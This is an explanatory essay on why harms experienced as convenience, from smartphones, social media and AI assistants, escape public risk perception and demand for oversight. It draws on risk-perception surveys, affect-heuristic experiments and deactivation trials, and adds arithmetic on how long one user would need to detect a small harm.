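# Why harms experienced as convenience escape public risk perception, and what follows for AI

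## What the claim says, and how perceived risk is measured

A smartphone is useful nearly every time its owner picks it up, whether to find an address, send a message or pass ten minutes at a bus stop. Over several years, the same habit may also harm the owner's sleep and concentration. Researchers dispute how large these harms are, and many users may not be harmed at all. If the harm exists, it comes from repeated use and isn't noticeable on any particular day, so the owner mostly remembers the phone as helpful.

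A diffuse harm is one spread so thinly over people or years that no single event shows it. Regulation of dangerous products often starts with people who feel endangered, and a diffuse harm may never make anyone feel that way. The claim is that, as a result, users will rarely demand oversight of a product that harms people slightly and slowly while each use feels like a convenience. Oversight here means that someone other than the user or the company checks the product and can limit it. People have long made this claim about phones and social media, and it now extends to AI assistants (general-purpose AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks) and AI companions (AI systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants).

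### Three assertions in one

The claim packs together three assertions, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

The claim first requires that the harm exist, because if it does not, users who are not worried are right. Heavy phone users may sleep badly because of the phone, or they may use the phone because they cannot sleep, and asking them how worried they are will not show which is true.

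The claim also requires that users underrate the harm. This is hard to establish because it requires knowing both how large people think the harm is and how large it actually is. Both figures exist for causes of death. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the toll of 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to underestimate deaths from unspectacular causes that kill one person at a time and that many people survive. A slow harm from a phone resembles those causes more than it resembles a plane crash, which makes it plausible that users underrate it but does not prove that they do. No one keeps comparable statistics on lost concentration, and a user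 may see the harm clearly and still decide that the phone is worth it.

Lastly, the claim requires that users not demand oversight, which does not follow from its other parts. A person can feel unharmed and still want rules to protect children or strangers. In late 2026, large majorities of Americans, including frequent AI users, told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI. That counts as demand for oversight, though agreeing with a poll question is the weakest form of it.

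The remedy depends on which assertion is true. Warnings help if people underrate a harm. But if they already know about it and want limits, more information would change little, because the obstacle is politics or the difficulty of giving up the product.

### From harm to oversight

Suppose the phone does cost its owner an hour of sleep a week. Before any regulator looks into it, five things ordinarily have to happen:

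1. The owner notices, which means connecting the tiredness with the phone.
2. The owner judges the loss serious enough to bother about.
3. The owner acts, by using the phone less, complaining or switching to something else.
4. The harm becomes a public issue, as complaints or research findings reach newspapers, doctors and schools.
5. The issue becomes political: voters care about it enough, next to everything else they want from government, to press for oversight.

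Real cases can skip steps. A parent may notice what a child does not, and an epidemiologist may find a harm that no user ever felt. Still, when a harm is diffuse, the process can stop at any step, and evidence that people complete one step gives little reason to expect that they will complete the next.

In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff describes a comparable chain for the hazard itself, meaning any activity or technology that produces a risk. In the example of a car crash, the chain runs from a need (food) through a want (a shopping trip) and a choice of technology (the car) to an initiating event (the driver loses control), then to the collision, the head injury and the death. People can intervene between any two stages, for example with a bus service, a median divider, a seat belt or an ambulance. Lost sleep has almost none of the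 middle stages. There is no collision, so police and reporters have nothing to attend. Reporters also favour events. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers ran more than three times as many articles on accidents as on diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people.

### Reading acceptance off behaviour

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at UCLA, tried to work out, without surveying people, which risks the public accepts. He compared the death rates of common activities with the money value of their benefits, assuming that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the two by trial and error. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he concluded that accepted risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit would go with eight times the risk. He also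 concluded that, for the same benefit, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

By that reasoning the smartphone passed its test long ago. People buy it freely, carry it everywhere and replace it when it breaks.

Starr's arithmetic was fragile, however. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that the curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. The two fitted lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them, and Otway and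 Cohen called any such ratio speculative. Starr had not presented the ratio as a law. In a letter from UCLA (1970) to Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford biologist who had discussed Starr's paper in a newspaper column, he stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory and denied that he had tried to set standards for society.

The other problem is that behaviour does not show what people knew, and better data would not have solved it. Otway and Cohen point out that death statistics cannot measure how dangerous drivers thought driving was. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, observe that bad drivers make trip after trip without mishap, take this as proof of their skill, and see no reason to wear a seat belt. An unbelted driver seems to accept a risk but may not believe there is one. Use can also grow for reasons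 unrelated to safety. Otway and Cohen note that real disposable income rose about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, so perhaps more people drove because more people could afford to.

The gap between using a product and knowingly accepting its risk should be widest when the harm is diffuse, because users never have an accident that shows them they misjudged the risk. Policy may still neglect such risks. *Risk within reason* argues that society puts too little effort into reducing voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet.

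### Asking people instead

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon a questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to food colouring. Such questionnaires measure perceived risk, meaning how dangerous people judge a hazard to be, regardless of how dangerous it actually is.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013, keeping its wording as far as they could. One group of respondents ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so a 20 meant twice the risk. Another group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. Those who answered "too high" wrote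 how many times safer the item would need to be. Finally, respondents rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including how voluntary the exposure is, how soon the harm follows and whether people dread it.

The nine ratings overlap a good deal. For instance, hazards that kill many people at once also tend to inspire dread, and new ones tend to seem poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measures with a few independent ones, and found that two dimensions were enough. As Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* describes them, dread risk covers how catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable a hazard feels, and unknown risk covers how new, delayed, unobservable and poorly understood its effects seem. Fox-Glassman and Weber found much the same two dimensions, which accounted for 84% of the variance in their ratings.

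Dread matters most for oversight. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople judge it, the more they want the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favour. Experts judge risk mainly by expected deaths per year. Laypeople can also estimate yearly deaths when asked, but they mean more than that by "risk".

The other dimension is how unknown a risk is. Contrary to what one might expect, people saw less danger in the more unknown risks among the 30 items in 2013. Newness by itself raised perceived risk, but hazards with delayed and obscure effects scored low overall. If that holds more widely, users are unlikely to be wary of a slow harm just because nobody understands it yet.

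Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky objected early on that such studies ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. The objection is fair, because a questionnaire can show how people judge a hazard but not whether that judgment will become a public issue.

### What changed between 1978 and 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited respondents online across the United States and kept 75 of them. These respondents ranked the 30 items by risk in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Opinions about whether the risks were tolerable had changed a lot. The share of judgments that an item should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26% in 2013, when two thirds of judgments were that the present risk was acceptable.

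Part of the drop may come from the samples, since the League's members were liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that regulation and better technology had reduced many of the risks. Two samples of about 75 people are too small to show which explanation is right. But if Fox-Glassman and Weber are right, some of the calm in 2013 resulted from earlier oversight and is not evidence that the oversight was unnecessary.

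They also found that perceived risk and the wish for more safety had come apart. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they judged highest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns topped the list for risk with a score of 77, and smoking stood near the top with 56, yet the average respondent wanted neither made much safer. (An average can hide a quarrel here, with some people wanting handguns far safer and others content to see them riskier.)

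Motor vehicles are an exception. The people who had judged risks wanted them about eight times safer, and those who had judged benefits wanted them about five times safer. The exact multiple deserves little weight because the risk group had only 33 people, and a few of them probably typed in very large numbers. The group wanted skiing about 12 times safer, even though they rated it below average for risk. Police work drew a similar figure. Still, few products are as convenient or familiar as the car, and people wanted it safer, so convenience alone does not remove the wish for safety. The car's harm is immediate and visible, unlike the phone's.

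### Where a smartphone might fall

Neither study included smartphones. The table shows Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 average ratings for three hazards. The last column illustrates how people might rate smartphones, but it is a guess and is not based on a survey.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Motor vehicles | Smoking | X-rays | Smartphone (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | Low, unless work or school requires one |
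| Immediate to delayed | 2.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | High |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | Middle to high |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | Middle to high |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | High: the owner can put it down |
| New to old | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | Middle |
| Kills singly to kills many at once | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Low |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Low |
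| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 | Low |

On this guess, the phone scores low on dread and fairly high on unknown risk. Food colouring and X-rays have roughly that profile, and respondents gave them risk scores of only 17 and 20. The phone is also pleasant to use, and people tend to see less risk in things they like (the affect heuristic).

The profile does not determine the outcome. Respondents wanted food colouring made about three times safer despite its low score. They thought smoking harms people about as slowly as X-rays do, yet it scored 56. Smoking is much deadlier, but respondents also thought that smokers know their risk far better than X-ray patients know theirs.

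The scales are poorly suited to phones in one respect. The main question was about the risk of dying, and several of the nine scales ask about death or injury. Lost sleep and poor concentration seldom kill anyone directly, so phones could harm every owner slightly and still get a low score. That score would be accurate about deaths, but it wouldn't show whether users underestimate the other harms.

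## Why a useful and pleasant tool seems safe

People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, linked this pattern to each person's overall evaluation of the technology. The pattern is odd because a product's benefits and risks often have little to do with each other. A phone is useful for its maps and messages, while any harm it does is to sleep and concentration, so the quality of its maps is no evidence of how it affects sleep.

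Among the things people use, risk and benefit may rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reason that society would have banned anything both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain are mostly beneficial. Yet people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. To explain this, the researchers proposed the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by how good or bad they feel about it.

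### One feeling behind two judgments

Finucane and colleagues suggest that people often judge both the risks and the benefits of a product from the good or bad feeling that past experience has attached to it. This takes less time and knowledge than listing the possible harms, estimating how likely each one is and adding them up.

A little algebra shows what follows. Let B and R be the benefit and the risk that a person would report after weighing the evidence on each separately, and let A be the feeling, positive if good and negative if bad. The feeling raises one judgment and lowers the other:

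- perceived benefit = B + mA
- perceived risk = R − nA

Here m and n are positive numbers that measure how strongly the feeling affects each judgment. If B, R and A vary independently from product to product, the covariance of the two perceptions, which measures how they vary together, is −mn times the variance of A. It is negative as long as people like some products more than others, even though B and R are unrelated. If the feeling contributes as much variation to each judgment as the evidence does, the correlation between the two perceptions is −0.5.

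In practice, people also like things partly because they are useful, and they judge things they like to be less risky. This makes the covariance between perceived benefit and perceived risk more negative, and it is how a convenient product comes to seem safe.

### Counting the benefit twice

People weigh perceived risk against perceived benefit when they decide whether to use something. Fox-Glassman and Weber give a simple formula for this, which Weber had developed with two other colleagues:

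risk taking = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

The number b measures how much a person minds risk. Suppose someone with a b of 1 rates an AI assistant 6 for benefit and 4 for risk. An update then makes the assistant more useful and pleasant, which raises its benefit by two points without changing its risk.

| | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Inclination to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 6 | 4 | 2 |
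| After it, judging risk separately | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After it, with the affect heuristic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the user feels better about the assistant and so perceives one point less risk. The update increased the benefit by two points, but the user's inclination to use the assistant rose by three, because the user also counted part of the improvement as added safety, which the update did not provide.

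The error grows with b because cautious people give more weight to their estimate of the risk. For a cautious person with a b of 2, the inclination starts at −2 and should rise to 0, but the affect heuristic raises it to 2.

### What happened when researchers changed one judgment

If people use feelings to save effort, they should rely on them more when hurried. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items on seven-point scales. About half of the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. The researchers excluded cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would have dominated the result, and correlated risk with benefit within each student's answers. The correlation averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. The difference was in the predicted direction but fell just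 short of significance, even on a one-sided test.

Mobile phones were among the items, and they did not fit the prediction. Students with unlimited time who thought phones more beneficial also tended to think them less risky. The correlation was −0.44, the strongest for any item in that group, compared with −0.36 among hurried students. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the results for single items are weak evidence, but these students evidently connected a phone's usefulness with its safety even without time pressure.

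Another of their experiments is more relevant to convenient products. In it, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. The texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, depending on the group. A text about benefits contained no information about risks, so someone reasoning only from the text would not have changed the risk rating.

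Most of the average ratings moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After people read a text about nuclear power's good safety record, their mean rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their mean rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. In Weber's formula, with b set at 1, those changes add up to a gain of 1.64 points. Nearly half of the gain came from the benefit rating, although the text was about safety.

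Individual answers were less consistent. The texts shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. For two of the three technologies, nuclear power and food preservatives, reading that the benefits were low did not lead people to see the risks as higher.

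*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not address, in points on a ten-point scale.

| The text described | Prediction | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
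| Low benefit | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |
| High risk | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |

Overall the negative relation was strong. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the shift in the rating that the text addressed and the shift in the other rating correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. (These figures compare group averages, so they make the effect look more regular than it is in any one person.)

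The argument about convenient products depends on the high-benefit result, which held up, though its size is less certain. Neither team included a group that read a neutral text, so part of the fall in ratings may come from rating the same thing twice. If rating twice shifts everyone's answers equally, the fairest estimate of the effect is the 0.48-point difference between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups. That is a modest effect for one paragraph of text, and years of pleasant use might have a larger one, but these experiments did not test that.

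The low-benefit result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Readers cut their benefit ratings considerably, yet they saw no more risk than before. Efendic and colleagues offer two explanations. News of a low benefit may stir too little feeling to change how people see the risk, or people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. Either way, convincing people that an app is less useful than they thought will probably not make them warier of it.

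Information about risk had more effect. Benefit ratings in the high-risk and low-risk groups moved 1.75 points apart, so people who learn of a danger also see less benefit in the product. The false sense of safety can therefore be corrected, at least where someone can point to a clear danger. Pointing to one is difficult when the harm is diffuse and researchers disagree about its size.

Mood may matter too. In the American sample, people who reported a more pleasant mood during the survey linked risk and benefit slightly more closely. This would help a product that puts its users in a good mood seem safe, but the effect was small, and the researchers measured mood without trying to change it.

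### Whether feeling is the cause

None of these experiments shows that a feeling connects the two judgments, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge. People may, for instance, simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

Another possibility matters more for phones and AI assistants. Finucane and colleagues allow that some people may answer a question about risk by weighing the risks against the benefits. A phone owner who thinks "I lose some sleep, but it's worth it" might then give the phone a low risk rating. A survey would record that owner as seeing little danger, even though they had not underestimated the harm or counted the benefit twice.

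A result from Fox-Glassman and Weber fits this explanation. They told one group to rate risks while ignoring benefits, and another to rate benefits while ignoring risks. The two groups' average ratings were practically uncorrelated, with benefit accounting for 0.5% of the variation in risk. If general liking had shaped both sets of ratings, one group should have rated popular technologies as beneficial and the other should have rated them as safe. But the 30 hazards included some, such as surgery and fire fighting, that people value highly and know to be dangerous, so a pleasant gadget may be easier to misjudge.

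A large Swedish survey is harder to reconcile with the idea of a mental shortcut. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked 3,228 people about five technologies, including vaccines, pesticides and food additives, and measured how much each person enjoys thinking. They expected the negative relation to be strongest among people who avoid mental effort. Instead, perceived harm and benefit to humans correlated at between −0.39 and −0.60, depending on the technology, among the people who most enjoy thinking. Among those who least enjoy it, the correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44.

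Part of this may be an artefact. The people who least enjoy thinking rated nearly everything just above the middle of the scale, and respondents who tick similar numbers all the way down a long questionnaire will produce positive correlations whatever they believe. But that doesn't explain the negative correlations among the people who most enjoy thinking. Perhaps they had firmer opinions for or against each technology and answered consistently with them. If so, urging users to think harder about a product they like may not lead them to judge its risks separately from its benefits.

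The experiments show that praising a technology's benefits lowers its perceived risk. To find out whether people have misjudged the harm or merely accepted it, researchers would have to ask about particular harms, such as how much sleep respondents think they lose because of their phones.

### Choice, control, familiarity and other people's risk

Convenient products have other features that may reassure even users who don't like the products. People choose to use them, feel in control of them and know them well, and they may think any harm will fall on someone else.

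Choice and control are hard to separate because voluntary hazards strongly tend to be controllable. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the correlation between the two was −0.80 (negative because the scales run in opposite directions). The more controllable a hazard seemed, the less people dreaded it, with a correlation of −0.70. People dreaded involuntary hazards somewhat more than voluntary ones, but that correlation was only 0.39 and not statistically significant. Together, the three correlations imply that among equally controllable hazards, people dread the involuntary ones slightly less, with a correlation of about −0.40. Choosing a risk thus seems to calm people mainly because they feel in control of it. However, these are correlations between average ratings of 30 hazards, and no one varied choice or control experimentally. A phone owner controls each decision to pick up the phone,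 which may feel like control over the whole habit.

Studies conflict on whether people who are more familiar with AI see less risk in it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 Germans and found that those who felt readier to understand and use AI saw less risk in it, with a correlation of −0.175. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that, in a survey of Chinese adults, those with higher AI literacy saw more benefit and also more risk. Knowing a technology well can make its dangers seem ordinary, but it can also make people aware of dangers they had never considered.

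Unlike the affect heuristic, the belief that others are more at risk than oneself lets people see that a hazard is serious and still make an exception for themselves. Some bad drivers, for example, take each trip without an accident as proof of their skill. Any one driver may be right to feel safer than average, but if nearly all drivers feel that way, many must be wrong. Phone owners may likewise worry about teenagers' sleep but never about their own.

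Brauner and colleagues asked respondents how risky each AI development would be for them personally and how harmful it would be for society. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93, so closely that the researchers dropped the question about society. But the correlation shows only that the ratings rise and fall together. It would have been the same if everyone had rated the danger to society a full point higher than the danger to themselves. To measure optimism about one's own risk, the researchers would have to compare the levels of the two sets of ratings.

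### Does it hold for AI?

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. The public respondents each judged 15 out of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as diagnosing illness or determining warfare. Those who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, much as the affect heuristic predicts. Among the experts, the correlation was −0.30. Expertise may help people judge risk and benefit separately, although the expert group was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts.

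The researchers also estimated how much each judgment contributed to a person's overall view of AI, from negative to positive. For the public, perceived benefit had a weight of 0.70 and perceived risk −0.36, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. For the experts, it counted about a third as much. In Weber's formula, the public's weights would correspond to a b of roughly 0.5. Removing the point of perceived risk in the earlier example would then raise the inclination to use the assistant by only half a point. But the risks people do perceive would also deter them less.

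The figure of one half calls for some caution. Asking whether a development is positive or negative is close to asking how people feel about it. If that feeling also shapes their benefit ratings, benefit will get a large weight for that reason alone. The ratio also depends on whether one compares people or statements. When Brauner and colleagues compared the average ratings of the 71 statements, risk had nearly three quarters of the weight of benefit.

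AI in general did not seem safe to these Germans, who on average rated the 71 developments at 35 for risk and −5 for benefit on a scale from −100 to 100. But they rated AI as a conversation partner in elderly care at −6 for risk, among the three lowest scores, and their overall verdict on it was the second most favourable. A pleasant use of AI can evidently seem safe to people who find AI as a whole alarming, which may be one reason why frequent users tell pollsters they want more regulation. However, a use of AI did not have to seem useful to seem safe. Respondents also saw little risk in AI that creates valuable works of art, though they considered such AI nearly useless.

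The Chinese survey is a harder test because it separates several reasons for thinking well of AI. Interviewers visited homes in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and collected 10,294 valid responses. The main analysis covers the 6,617 people who did not answer "do not know" to key questions. It distinguishes four forms of trust in automated systems: a general readiness to trust them, and beliefs in their competence, their benevolence (acting in the user's interest) and their integrity (keeping to accepted principles).

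All four forms of trust were associated with more perceived benefit, but only belief in benevolence was associated with less perceived risk (coefficient −0.20). On a simple affect account, every form should have been associated with both. Beliefs in competence and integrity had no reliable relation to perceived risk, and people with a general readiness to trust saw slightly more risk (0.07). *Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this combination of more perceived benefit and more perceived risk "vigilant trust" and suggests that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it and so notice both its advantages and its dangers.

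There are less interesting explanations. Respondents rated benefits and risks by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both. The benefits were also mostly personal and practical, such as convenience and efficiency, while the risks included job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms. Enjoying a tool may do little to calm worries about other people's jobs, and could still make its user less alert to a slow personal harm. And since respondents took the survey only once, it cannot show whether trust changed their view of the risks or their view of the risks changed their trust.

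Even so, the results suggest that not every good opinion of AI makes it seem safe. People can think a system is capable and principled without thinking it less risky. Lower perceived risk went with the belief that the system acts in the user's interest. A friendly, attentive manner might encourage that belief more than technical skill does, though the survey did not test this.

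## Why one user cannot detect a small, slow harm

A phone owner who set aside any fondness for the phone and judged its risks separately from its benefits would still have to notice the harm. If the harm is small, close attention to their own moods may never reveal it. Researchers looking for such small effects recruit hundreds or thousands of people, pay some of them to give up an app, and compare them with people who keep it. Their results indicate how large the harm might be, and so how hard it would be for one person to notice.

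### Paying people to log off

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with others who stayed, about 1,600 people in all (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher, a small gain compared with how much well-being ordinarily varies from person to person.

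About four in five of the people who left Facebook agreed that the break had been good for them, and weeks later those who had left were still using it about a fifth less than people who had stayed. But they had also come to appreciate what they missed, such as the news, and their overall opinion of whether Facebook was good or bad for them barely changed.

The follow-up, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), was about 20 times larger. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same study. Afterwards, participants reported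 how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested.

A gain of 0.060 SD would move the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd.

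In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone owners to install an app that blocked all mobile internet for two weeks but left calls and texts working. One group did this immediately and the other two weeks later. Well-being, mental health and performance on an attention test all improved.

| Given up | People | Time off | Gain in well-being | View of the product afterwards |
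|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,600 | 4 weeks | 0.09 SD | Most called the break good for them; overall verdict nearly unchanged |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.060 SD | Not reported |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.041 SD | Not reported |
| Mobile internet | 467 | 2 weeks | 0.45, on a different scale | Not reported; phone use stayed somewhat lower |

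The 0.45 looks far larger than the other figures partly because Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of the changes, while the other teams divided by the spread among people. Measured against the spread among people, the means and standard errors in Castelo and colleagues' paper imply a gain of roughly a quarter of an SD, after subtracting the small gain in the group that was still waiting.

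That is still several times the Facebook effect, but the participants were unusual in that most (83%) were motivated to cut down on their phone use. They also knew the study was about phones and well-being, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The attention test is less vulnerable to this bias. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block running for at least 10 of the 14 days, which suggests that full compliance might have had a larger effect. Daily screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended.

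Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but many people improved without a block. In the first two weeks, 47% of participants still waiting for their block improved in well-being, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If those changes were independent, 86% of these participants would have improved on at least one outcome. (The true figure is probably lower, since well-being and mental health tend to move together.) People's scores change for many reasons, and a user who tries a break sees only the total change, not how much of it the break caused.

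### How many days would it take?

A careful user could copy the researchers by recording a daily mood score, spending some days with the app and some without it, and comparing the two averages. Let *s* be the usual spread of the user's daily mood scores, *d* the app's true effect, and *n* the number of days of each kind. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2/*n*), which is how far it typically differs from *d* by chance.

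Researchers conventionally want no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both standards, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

To detect an effect of 0.06 SD, a user would need about 4,400 days with the app and 4,400 without it (2 × 7.84 / 0.0036 for each), or 24 years in total.

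| True effect on the user | Days of each kind | Years of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 SD (average for Instagram) | 9,300 | 26 |
| 0.060 SD (average for Facebook) | 4,400 | 12 |
| 0.111 SD (Instagram, women aged 18 to 24) | 1,300 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 SD (a badly affected user) | 63 | 0.2 |
| 1 SD (a very badly affected user) | 16 | 0.04 |

The same formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two equal groups, and that number is large when the effect is small. Allcott and colleagues assigned about 5,400 people to leave Facebook. A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), applies the design to AI assistants over two weeks. With 625 participants, it could detect an effect of 0.3 SD but would probably have missed one as small as Facebook's.

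A user might settle for weaker evidence than a scientist would. Someone might give up Facebook for 30 days and compare their mood with 30 ordinary days. If the app lowers this person's mood by 0.06 SD, the standard error of the comparison, 0.26 SD, is more than four times the effect. The month without Facebook would then look better 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the app were harmless. To get the direction right 80% of the time, the user would need about 390 days with Facebook and 390 without it.

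These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the day-to-day spread of one person's mood equals the SD in the trial, which measured how much people differed in their reports on a whole month. Someone whose mood varies half as much would need a quarter as many days, or about three years of each kind. The second is that the days are independent. Moods carry over, though, and with a correlation of 0.3 between one day and the next, a user comparing long stretches with and without the app would need about 8,100 days of each.

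A user could reduce the carry-over by choosing at random each day whether to use the app. But that works only if the harm appears on the day of use and disappears by the next. A slow harm, such as a gradually weakening ability to concentrate, would affect days with and without the app, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Averages can also hide people who are much worse affected. An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone loses 0.06 SD, or that 6% of users lose a full SD and the rest lose nothing. Those 6% could detect the problem within about a month. Allcott and colleagues found some sign of such differences. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the effect in any other group, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Even among these women, the average user would need years to detect the effect.

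People can recognize a harm without comparing averages if they can watch it happen step by step. Someone still scrolling at one in the morning can work out without statistics why the next day is hard. The arithmetic therefore applies best to harms without visible steps, such as a slightly lower mood.

### Moving baselines and misremembered hours

Outside an experiment, a user's normal state changes while the harm accumulates. A loss of 0.06 SD spread evenly over five years is 0.001 SD a month. Over those years the user also gets older, changes jobs and perhaps has children, and any of these could affect mood or sleep far more. Public events also affect mood. In the trial before the 2020 election, the control groups' emotional state was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse at the end than at the beginning or a month later, a larger change than the effect of either platform.

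A long-time user also cannot know what she would be like if she had never used the product. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) imagines Alice, who began using social media heavily when she was young and picked up the habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks away from the apps may do little to break that habit. Alice could reasonably conclude that the apps were not the problem, even though the harm they caused had outlasted the break. Or the novelty of quitting might lift her mood temporarily, and she would then overrate the benefit.

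Comparing herself with her friends would not help the user much either, because they use the same apps. And if she is troubled that her whole class now socialises online, her classmates will still do so after she logs off.

Poor memory makes the harm harder to detect. People's estimates of their phone time are "notoriously unreliable", according to *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*. Suppose a user, instead of quitting, compares days of heavy and light use from memory. If half the variation in remembered use is random error, the user needs about twice as many days to find the same effect. More days will not help if the error is not random. For example, a person who feels wretched may look back on the day and assume the phone took up most of it.

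People also misjudge what they do instead of using a platform they quit. In the 2018 experiment, participants reported that much of the time they saved went to offline activities. The later trial tracked app use on some participants' phones and found that about three quarters of the time saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did practically all the time saved by leaving Instagram. Someone who thinks "I quit for a month and felt no different" may have spent most of the saved time on YouTube and TikTok.

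Allcott and colleagues also checked whether ordinary survey methods would have reproduced their experimental results. They compared heavy users with light ones, and the same people at different times. Both methods produced estimates with errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. A user who looks back over a few months and links mood to phone use is informally making the second comparison, with a sample of one.

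### Small for each person, large for a country

An effect that no user can detect may still matter to a health service. If a measure of distress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the worst-off 5% of people need help, the threshold for needing help is 1.645 SD above the average. If a product then raises everyone's distress by 0.06 SD, the threshold is only 1.585 SD above the new average, and about 5.65% of people are beyond it. In a population of 100 million, about 650,000 more people would need help.

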